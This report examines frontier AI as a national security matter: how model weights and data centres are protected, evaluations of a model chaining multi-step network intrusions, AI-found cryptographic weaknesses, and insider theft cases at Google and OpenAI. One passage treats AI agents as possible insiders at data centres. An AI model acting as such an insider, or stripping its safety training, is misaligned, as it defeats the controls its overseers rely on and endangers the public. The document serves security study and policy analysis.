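# National security and frontier AI: protecting model weights and data centres, and the parts played by governments and defence contractors

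## Model weights, compute and the organisations involved

A frontier AI model is an artificial intelligence system at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights. Producing and using these weights takes a great many specialised chips and buildings that can power and cool them, together called compute. Private companies own most of the world's frontier weights and compute. Governments are interested in protecting them because a system that can find flaws in software or sift intelligence is useful to whoever holds it, and because rival states have spies and missiles that a company's security department would not ordinarily plan for.

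### Weights, training and running a model

A language model's software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers in the tables are the weights. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND (2024) uses "weights" for everything a model learns in training, including the biases, which are constants the model adds after multiplying.

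Training sets the values. At the start they are random. The training program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that really followed, and computes a single number for the error, the loss L. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step against its slope:

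w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update over trillions of tokens. Later stages make the same kind of update using graded answers and practice tasks. During these stages the model acquires most of its skill at following instructions and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is stored in the same file as its skills.

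Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The chips load them, process the user's text, pick the next token from the probabilities, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. This costs far less than training. RAND quoted estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent of computing to process a thousand tokens. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the gap explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Besides chips, the thief needs the architecture, which describes the model's layers and where each weight belongs in them. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can remember it and an attacker might infer it from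 the structure of the weights file.

RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. A weight takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, so a model with a trillion weights would fill two terabytes, or one terabyte in an 8-bit format. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold that much.

A model's weights exist in many copies during daily work. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guideline from the US Commerce Department, describe sites so dense with hardware that something fails every day and sometimes every hour. Training programs therefore save checkpoints, which are snapshots from which a run can resume, and the late checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. Serving customers requires more copies, because the chips that answer requests must hold the weights in their own fast memory. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI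 data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips across three states, most of them doing inference. A Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 21 chips, and half a million chips could hold over 20,000 copies at once. The real number is surely lower, because each copy also needs working space and a fleet runs several models, but it is unlikely to be small.

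Copies of the weights have also been kept outside the data centre. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on defending AI against states, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected developers to cut back. Partners hold copies too. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's statement of October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, its technology partner. Everyone else used the models through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers without transferring the weights.

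All this applies to closed models. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value.

### Compute, from chip to data centre

The basic unit of compute is the accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. Fast memory beside each accelerator holds the weights and intermediate results. Short, fast links join the accelerators in a rack, 72 of them in one common Nvidia design, and a second network joins the racks into a cluster in which tens of thousands of chips can work on one training run. The cluster also relies on storage systems for data and checkpoints, a gateway that receives customers' requests, and management machines from which administrators can reconfigure everything else. The data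 centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses this equipment and supplies it with electricity and cooling.

One of the largest AI data centres is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses them, according to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. In October 2026 the campus had 18 working buildings, an estimated cost of $39.3 billion, and computing power equal to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's usual unit of comparison. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, which for New Carlisle would be about 620 to 830 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. New Carlisle's capacity figure is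 an estimate, and about four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

New Carlisle led that ranking in early November 2026, but by the end of the month Epoch AI had put Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. The 99 sites on its list had a combined computing capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. Most of the large ones are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

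A training run can be spread across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links data centres in different places by dedicated fibre to train a model across them. This eases the shortage of power at any one location and gives some protection against a local failure, but it relies on long cables that an attacker can tap or cut.

### A file that anyone can copy and a site that anyone can see

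Much of what follows depends on a physical difference between model weights and data centres. Weights can be copied without removing the original, and the copy works just as well. The owner may never learn that the copy exists and has no way to recall it. A data centre cannot be quickly duplicated or moved out of danger. At New Carlisle, land clearing began in February 2024 and the first seven buildings were operating by June 2025, about sixteen months later. That is fast for construction on this scale, but a long wait for an operator that has just lost a site.

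The owner of an AI data centre also cannot hide it from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures sites from commercial satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation close by. Because nearly all the power that enters the chips leaves as heat, the analysts can estimate a site's size from its cooling. They estimate the capacity of one unit from the number and diameter of its fans, multiply by the number of units, and correct for the heat of other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

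Public permits fill many of the gaps in satellite imagery. Diesel generators need air-quality permits, many of which local governments publish online. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*, from a firm that sells data on such projects, describes a campus in Virginia whose landlord does not name its tenants. The firm read 774 permits for the surrounding roads and identified Meta and Microsoft as tenants. But Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling from above, and contracts over who uses which chips are often secret. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. A state with its own satellites can presumably do better than a private group using purchased images and public files, so it would be unwise for a defence plan to rely on an enemy not knowing where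 the large sites are.

Protecting weights means preventing anyone from copying the file out of the system, because a single theft is permanent and may go unnoticed. Data centres have to be kept standing and running, and an attack on one is obvious at once and can set the owner back months and billions of dollars. Thiergart adds sabotage that leaves no visible damage, in which an intruder corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the model underperforms. This can happen even when the weights have not been stolen and the site is intact.

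Protecting model weights also means protecting the data centre, because the weights have to be in the chips' memory whenever the model runs. RAND assumes that the size of the file helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and stop than a short document. It also assumes that commercial use makes the weights harder to protect, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours and the company cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold it. RAND tries to define how much protection is enough under these conditions with five security levels, which grade how well a developer could withstand increasingly skilled attackers.

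RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how that makes one developer's models better than another's is spread across code, messages, experiments and people's memories, rather than held in a single file that a company could lock away. Some of it could be shared in a brief conversation.

### Who owns, hosts and guards the technology

Frontier developers train the models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. A developer decides who on its staff can access the weights, and so has the first responsibility for keeping them secret.

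Cloud companies own or lease much of the compute. The largest in this report are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and specialist landlords build data halls and lease them to these companies. The split between developer and host matters for security because the party with most to lose from a theft often does not control the building. The host can even be a competitor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way problem of trust, in which customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights kept safe, and the site's operator has to guard against malicious code from either.

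Several US agencies come up repeatedly:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and sets the rules for protecting the government's classified systems. It knows a good deal about how states steal data, partly because it does so itself.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises the private owners of power grids, hospitals and similar infrastructure.
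- The Pentagon, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces. The NSA belongs to it.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and helps to write technical guidelines. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department.

Much of the government's present involvement is non-binding, as CAISI's role shows. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which CAISI produced with the institute's computer-security staff and opened to public comment in July 2026, is voluntary for private companies. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, staff and suppliers to a separate effort.

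Defence contractors are private firms whose main business includes selling to armed forces or intelligence agencies. They vary widely in what they could offer a data centre. Large weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman build missiles, radars and air defences under long government contracts. Newer technology firms, of which Palantir and Anduril are the best known, sell software, sensors and drones, and often develop a product before any ministry has ordered it. Service companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos and CACI mainly supply engineers and analysts who hold security clearances (official permission to see classified information) and work inside government systems.

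### Protecting AI, fighting with it, and protecting people from it

The subject here is how to protect AI from enemies who might steal weights and know-how or attack data centres, and the government policy that follows from this. Public debate about AI and national security mixes this subject with others. One is how armed forces should use AI, for instance to choose targets or steer drones, and what law and conscience allow. Another is how to protect the public from AI itself, whether a criminal misuses a model through its ordinary interface or the model does harm that nobody intended.

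These topics overlap. Thiergart notes that whoever steals the weights can strip out the safety training, so a theft by a foreign state can also put a model without refusals into the world. Securing the weights therefore helps protect the public. Military use gives a government a reason to care how well a supplier guards its models, and a source of leverage over that supplier. Thiergart also counts AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, among the possible insiders at a data centre, as do Guo and Tomlinson. Safeguards against disloyal employees may therefore have to work against the model as well.

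## The argument that advanced AI is a national security matter

The case for treating frontier AI as a matter of national security comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI gives whoever holds it a military or intelligence advantage.
2. A rival can steal that advantage or destroy it.
3. Capable states will try.
4. The companies that own the technology cannot prevent this alone, or will not.

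Governments must therefore act to protect it.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If rivals could build an equally good model within weeks, for example, a theft would gain them little and a government would have little reason to guard against one. Defending the first premise therefore requires showing that one state has a lasting lead over others, as well as that AI is useful to soldiers and spies. The conclusion is also vague, because it covers anything from free advice to nationalisation. It assumes that a government would protect models better than the companies would, which the premises do not establish.

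### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that spring. He later founded an investment fund based on his forecasts, so he has a financial stake in them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner started from the growth of what he called effective compute, the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that it had grown at least ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a good secondary-school pupil. He thought a similar jump by 2027 could well produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. A developer could then run a vast number of copies, which he expected to compress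 a decade of AI progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

The military part of the argument depends on that speed. Aschenbrenner pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps twenty or thirty years destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. If AI compresses decades of research into years, a country that gets there slightly earlier could have a comparable lead in weapons. A rival that stole the automated researcher's weights could run the same process and erase that lead. In 2024 he worried even more about the theft of training methods, because that year's models would soon be obsolete, while companies were already working out how to build much stronger ones. He thought that AI companies had the security of ordinary start-ups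 and that only a government could help them withstand a determined state. He expected the US government to have some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

His forecast of the physical build-out has been largely accurate. He projected that the largest cluster around 2026 would equal about a million H100 chips, draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's New Carlisle campus roughly matched that description in October 2026. This mostly shows that he was right about how much companies would spend. Whether models can replace AI researchers by 2027 is still open, and no developer has shown a decade of progress in a year. The argument for a decisive military lead depends on that step, so it remains untested. By December 2026, the best public evidence of an advantage concerned the two narrower abilities of finding ways into computer systems and finding weaknesses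 in cryptography.

### Finding ways into computer systems

Much of the evidence on computer systems concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and shared with selected firms but did not release to the public. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports that thousands of critical bugs were found within weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those who vouched for the model's ability.

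The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute first gave the model puzzles that required breaking into a small system and retrieving a hidden string of text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute then had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

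Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can link many stages of an attack without help, at least against a weakly defended target, but not that it could do so against an organisation that actively defends itself. But these results are for one model in spring 2026, and Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, by June.

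Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, made a much larger claim on 11 June, saying the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyber force, had reported that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quotes *The Economist*, which named General Joshua Rudd as Warner's source. Security Affairs and TechRadar both place the remark in a congressional hearing, but the quoted passage from *The Economist* gives only the date, which leaves the setting unclear.

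A longer quotation on Virtual Uncle, a personal blog, changes the meaning of Warner's remark. He was urging faster action and saying that the country could not rely on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO". He was mainly arguing for the fourth premise, that companies cannot be left to handle the problem, and mentioned the classified systems in passing.

There were good reasons to doubt Warner's claim as he put it. He was repeating what someone else had told him, and nobody had named the systems. Ten days later, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. TechRadar, citing the Associated Press, then reported a correction from US officials, who said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in nearly all the classified systems within hours during a controlled exercise, but had not exploited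 them.

The difference is large because a vulnerability is only a mistake in software or its configuration. An attacker still has to turn it into a working attack, reach the machine, and avoid notice for long enough to take something. Classified networks generally have no connection to the public internet, so reaching the machine may be the hardest part. Evaluators often give a model a starting position inside a network, or the source code, which a foreign attacker would have to obtain first. The corrected claim is evidence that Mythos greatly speeds up the search for flaws, even in systems that a specialist agency has tried to secure, but not that someone with Mythos could have quickly read American secrets.

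Even so, intelligence agencies want lists of flaws in a rival's systems, and fast searching would let them assemble one before the rival could make repairs. The rival can use the same list to fix its systems. Which side gains more depends on who has the model first and how quickly the owner can make changes. Attackers are also using AI in real attacks. Gongora, in *Digital security*, mentions that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though without details that would show how much the AI contributed.

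### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

Intelligence agencies have always valued the ability to read other people's messages, so a model that could weaken common encryption would be strong evidence for the first premise. In late 2026 the public heard about two sets of discoveries at almost the same time, and many people confused them.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to, and lets them check each other's identity. It uses calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA, one of the two systems in widest use, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The other system, elliptic-curve cryptography, starts from a public point G on a curve. A computer picks a secret whole number k and publishes

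Q = kG

which is G added to itself k times under the curve's own rule for addition. An eavesdropper sees G and Q and needs k. The best published general attack takes about √n steps, where n is the number of points in use. On a 256-bit curve n is close to 2^256, so the attack takes about 2^128 steps, far beyond any existing computer. A mathematical shortcut that cut this to 2^80 might bring it within reach of a wealthy state.

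A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both systems, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been publishing replacements, called post-quantum standards, since 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, they hide a secret list of numbers s in the equation

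b = As + e

where A and b are public and e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s by ordinary algebra.

Anthropic's public discovery concerned these replacements. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reproduces the company's announcement of 30 November 2026, which introduced four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4). The new attack is faster once n exceeds 65,536, but at n = 1,024 it takes 2^10,000 steps against 2^1,024 for the old one, which makes it useless at that size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 outside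 cryptographers, concluded that the real attack fell far short of compromising the current standards.

According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the Slack channel of an MIT workshop on 15 November. Rumours followed that the company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, a standard that banks and websites use everywhere. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) explains why people should have been slower to believe this. A result that weakens a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the system built on it, and an attack that works in theory may still be too slow to be practical.

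### The statements of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". It told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, said in a joint statement that the recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, compare the two statements and note that the NSA did not say in its guidance that any of the algorithms it told operators to remove were broken or weakened. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, adds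 that the agency did not identify the companies or the algorithms at risk.

The two statements are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The NSA was mainly addressing people who run military and classified networks. It warned that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation. If information must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption will take y years, and a practical attack is z years away, then the information is at risk whenever

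x + y > z

If diplomatic cables must stay secret for 20 years and the system that carries them takes five years to upgrade, any attack that arrives within 25 years puts them at risk. The password for a bank payment may need to stay secret for only a few minutes. A weakness can therefore be a serious problem for the NSA's clients long before it becomes urgent for the public.

The NSA used "significant threat" to describe the AI discoveries and quantum computing together, not the AI discoveries alone. The agencies' joint statement denied only that there was a threat that was both immediate and widespread. It did not rule out an attack that a few rich organisations could carry out now, or that many could carry out in several years. Neither statement is evidence that anyone had used the discoveries to read real messages.

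In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work out which systems were affected. He noticed that the NSA's list of unapproved algorithms to look for covered the two 256-bit elliptic-curve families in general use but not RSA. The agency also allowed a combination of old and post-quantum methods that it had previously opposed, apparently because this was the quickest upgrade available. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

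Part of this inference is weak, because the NSA's list follows its existing rules, which already excluded those curves from the algorithms approved for national security systems. Those rules already accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys, so RSA's absence from the list may mean little. But the agency also tolerated 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, and the usual estimates are that breaking it takes about 2^112 steps, compared with 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. Seeking out the curves while accepting 2,048-bit RSA makes most sense if the curves are now easier to break. The following day, according to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, one of the curves in question. According to Gongora, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince said that AI companies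 had briefed him. The inference about 256-bit curves is likely to be right, but it is much less certain that RSA is also weaker.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the NSA's announcement referred to these findings. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies agreed that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, but they said they had moved the upgrade of their own systems, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

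Outsiders therefore cannot check the central claim, and both companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. CNN reports that some security experts already suspected AI companies of making alarming predictions for commercial gain, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. However, the NSA had seen the findings and changed its advice, and several companies committed to expensive upgrades. They would be unlikely to all do this without good reason. The events are good evidence that AI can find weaknesses that interest an intelligence agency, in cryptography that specialists had studied for decades, but they don't show that AI can yet read encrypted messages at will.

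The episode also suggests that protecting AI takes more than protecting weights. A method for attacking a code is a document, and even 283 pages are tiny compared with terabytes of weights, so limits on how much data can leave a building would do little to stop its theft. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* discusses the danger that someone will steal such methods from the companies. It quotes Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, who says the companies must secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

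### Having the best model and making use of it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to the first premise on different grounds. He argues that countries become powerful more by using a technology throughout the economy than by inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he compares this account with the more familiar one, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of chemistry before the First World War, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and mechanised production across many industries. The large number of ordinary mechanical engineers it had trained mattered more than a few brilliant laboratories. Ding makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry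 in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where businesses adopted computers faster.

If AI works the same way, a country with slightly worse models but far more people who can use them may gain more than the country with the best model. Anyone who steals the weights would still have to find engineers, retrain staff and reorganise work to benefit from them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.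 They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to leave society more fragile. They would instead make society better able to withstand attacks. In computer security, they expect defenders to benefit from AI too, since a company can use it to find flaws in its own software before anyone else does.

This is a convincing account of economic power, but it fits cyber capability poorly. To break into a foreign ministry, an agency needs a model, some chips and a small group of skilled operators, rather than a retrained workforce, and it may get results in days. Codebreaking in the Second World War was similar. Reading German messages gave Britain an advantage although only about 10,000 people worked on the problem at the peak and almost nobody else knew of it. Wider adoption would have ruined the advantage, because the Germans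 would have changed their codes. The first premise requires only that AI provide a serious military or intelligence advantage for a while, not that it decide which country is richest in 2050, and the cyber evidence supports that much.

Still, Ding's point also applies to defence. A discovery about encryption offers little protection until thousands of organisations have replaced their software and equipment. A country with the world's best AI model could remain badly exposed because its hospitals and ministries were slow to upgrade. Matishak and Martin report that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. CNN cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that about half of all organisations on the internet had adopted more advanced cryptography or planned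 to.

Secrecy can make this worse. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company had to switch both off for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. Any firm using those models to repair its own software also lost access.

The length of the lead is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third developer could do the same. They wrote that American laboratories were not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a rival is six months behind, even perfect security preserves only a six-month lead. That could be enough time to repair the most important systems, but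 it is much less than the lasting supremacy in Aschenbrenner's essays. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Frontier models give their holders a useful and probably temporary advantage in cyber operations, while claims of a larger advantage still rest mostly on forecasts.

### What would count as evidence for the other premises

The claim that a rival can steal a country's AI advantage needs evidence that the rival could both take the technology and use it. The clearest evidence would be a confirmed theft, especially if investigators could show that the thief had run the model or built something with the stolen methods. A test in which hired attackers got the weights out of a realistic system would also count. Showing that a rival can destroy the advantage would require evidence of how badly an attack had damaged a data centre, how long repairs took, and whether the owner could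 move the work elsewhere. If the developer could carry on almost as before, the damage would be expensive but would not remove the country's advantage.

The absence of reported thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed. If a theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, someone who initially put the probability of a theft at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 44 per cent after hearing of none. Confidence that the weights are safe therefore has to come from knowing how they are defended.

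The best evidence that capable states will try to attack AI companies or data centres would be indictments, intelligence assessments and technical reports that tie a particular state to such an attempt. The NSA regularly publishes technical advisories on state-linked attacks, including one with the FBI on a China-linked group that attacks military targets and critical infrastructure. These attacks show a general willingness to target valuable systems, and it would be odd for such a state to ignore AI, but an attempt on an AI developer would be more direct proof. A state with good models of its own, or access to strong open-weight ones, has less motive to steal weights, though it might still want to damage a rival's data centres.

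The last premise combines two claims that need different evidence. One could show that companies *cannot* protect themselves by testing their defences against attackers with the skill and patience of a state, or by identifying necessary measures that only a government can take. For example, companies do not have intelligence agencies to tell them who is planning an attack, and they cannot lawfully shoot down missiles. A company might fail tests of its defences even if it spent all it could on security.

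Evidence that AI companies are unwilling to protect their models adequately, even when they are able to, would come from the security measures they refuse to pay for. A company has an obvious reason to protect its own property, but it does not bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose a measure costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it $100 million on average, so it has no commercial reason to buy it. If the same theft would also do $8 billion of harm to other people, the total saving is $500 million and the measure is worth having. Real cases of this kind would support a subsidy or a legal requirement, even if the company's engineers were capable of doing the work.

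The December discoveries somewhat weaken the suspicion that companies will not act. OpenAI and Anthropic say they promptly told the government what they had found, restricted access to it and tightened security around their most capable models. But reporting a discovery is easier than running a company as though a foreign intelligence service were trying to get in. Warner was also worried about developers that behave worse than Anthropic, and evidence from the most careful companies does not settle whether others will protect equally capable models.

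## How AI models and know-how are stolen, and what a thief gains

A rival can take four things from an AI company: a model's weights, the methods for training models, the behaviour of a finished model, or the company's plans. Each is stolen in a different way and has different uses, though news reports tend to call all of them "stealing AI".

### Weights, methods, behaviour and plans

Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. RAND points out that a thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research. The thief can also remove the model's refusals and use it without the developer seeing the questions. An attacker might reach the weights by breaking into the network, recruiting an employee, or tampering with equipment in the data centre, but would then have to get terabytes of data out unnoticed.

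RAND classes training methods as "algorithmic insights", a category that includes model designs, ways of choosing data, techniques applied after the main training, and tricks for running a model cheaply. A thief still has to train a model with a stolen method, but can reuse the method for every later model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

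A company can copy a model's behaviour by distillation. It sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. It doesn't get access to the weights, and it copies only the abilities that its questions bring out.

Stolen business or research plans can help a competitor decide where to spend money and an intelligence service decide whom to approach, though nobody can use them to run or train a model. Mint quotes Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First, which campaigns for stricter AI oversight. She argues that a spy can learn a lot from what a company is working on and who its partners are, without stealing a model.

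### Google's supercomputer designs

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding therefore took know-how for building and running the computers that train models, rather than for the training itself, and the department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

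While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This was optimistic, since he would still have needed a chip designer, a factory and a lot of money, but the documents might have shortened that work considerably. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) mentions the defence's argument that there was no proof anyone had used the material commercially.

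In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts from the January verdict. He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the prosecution's evidence about the government dated from after the copying, including Ding's application in late 2023 to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. The trade-secret convictions stand, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of 12 months minus one day, above the standard range of zero to six months.

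In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that the State Department imposed the sanctions and that Ding is appealing. The case is strong evidence that an insider can copy valuable AI secrets for most of a year, but no conviction now links the theft to a foreign government.

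### The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, on 9 October 2026. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), meetings in that room covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments and business partners. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting private conversations or trying to. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

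Prosecutors later alleged that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors also described a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. According to the complaint, the recorder was installed on 28 September, so if both dates are right, the recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device.

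OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). If the allegations are true, he mainly took business and research plans, and perhaps some technical methods discussed in the meetings.

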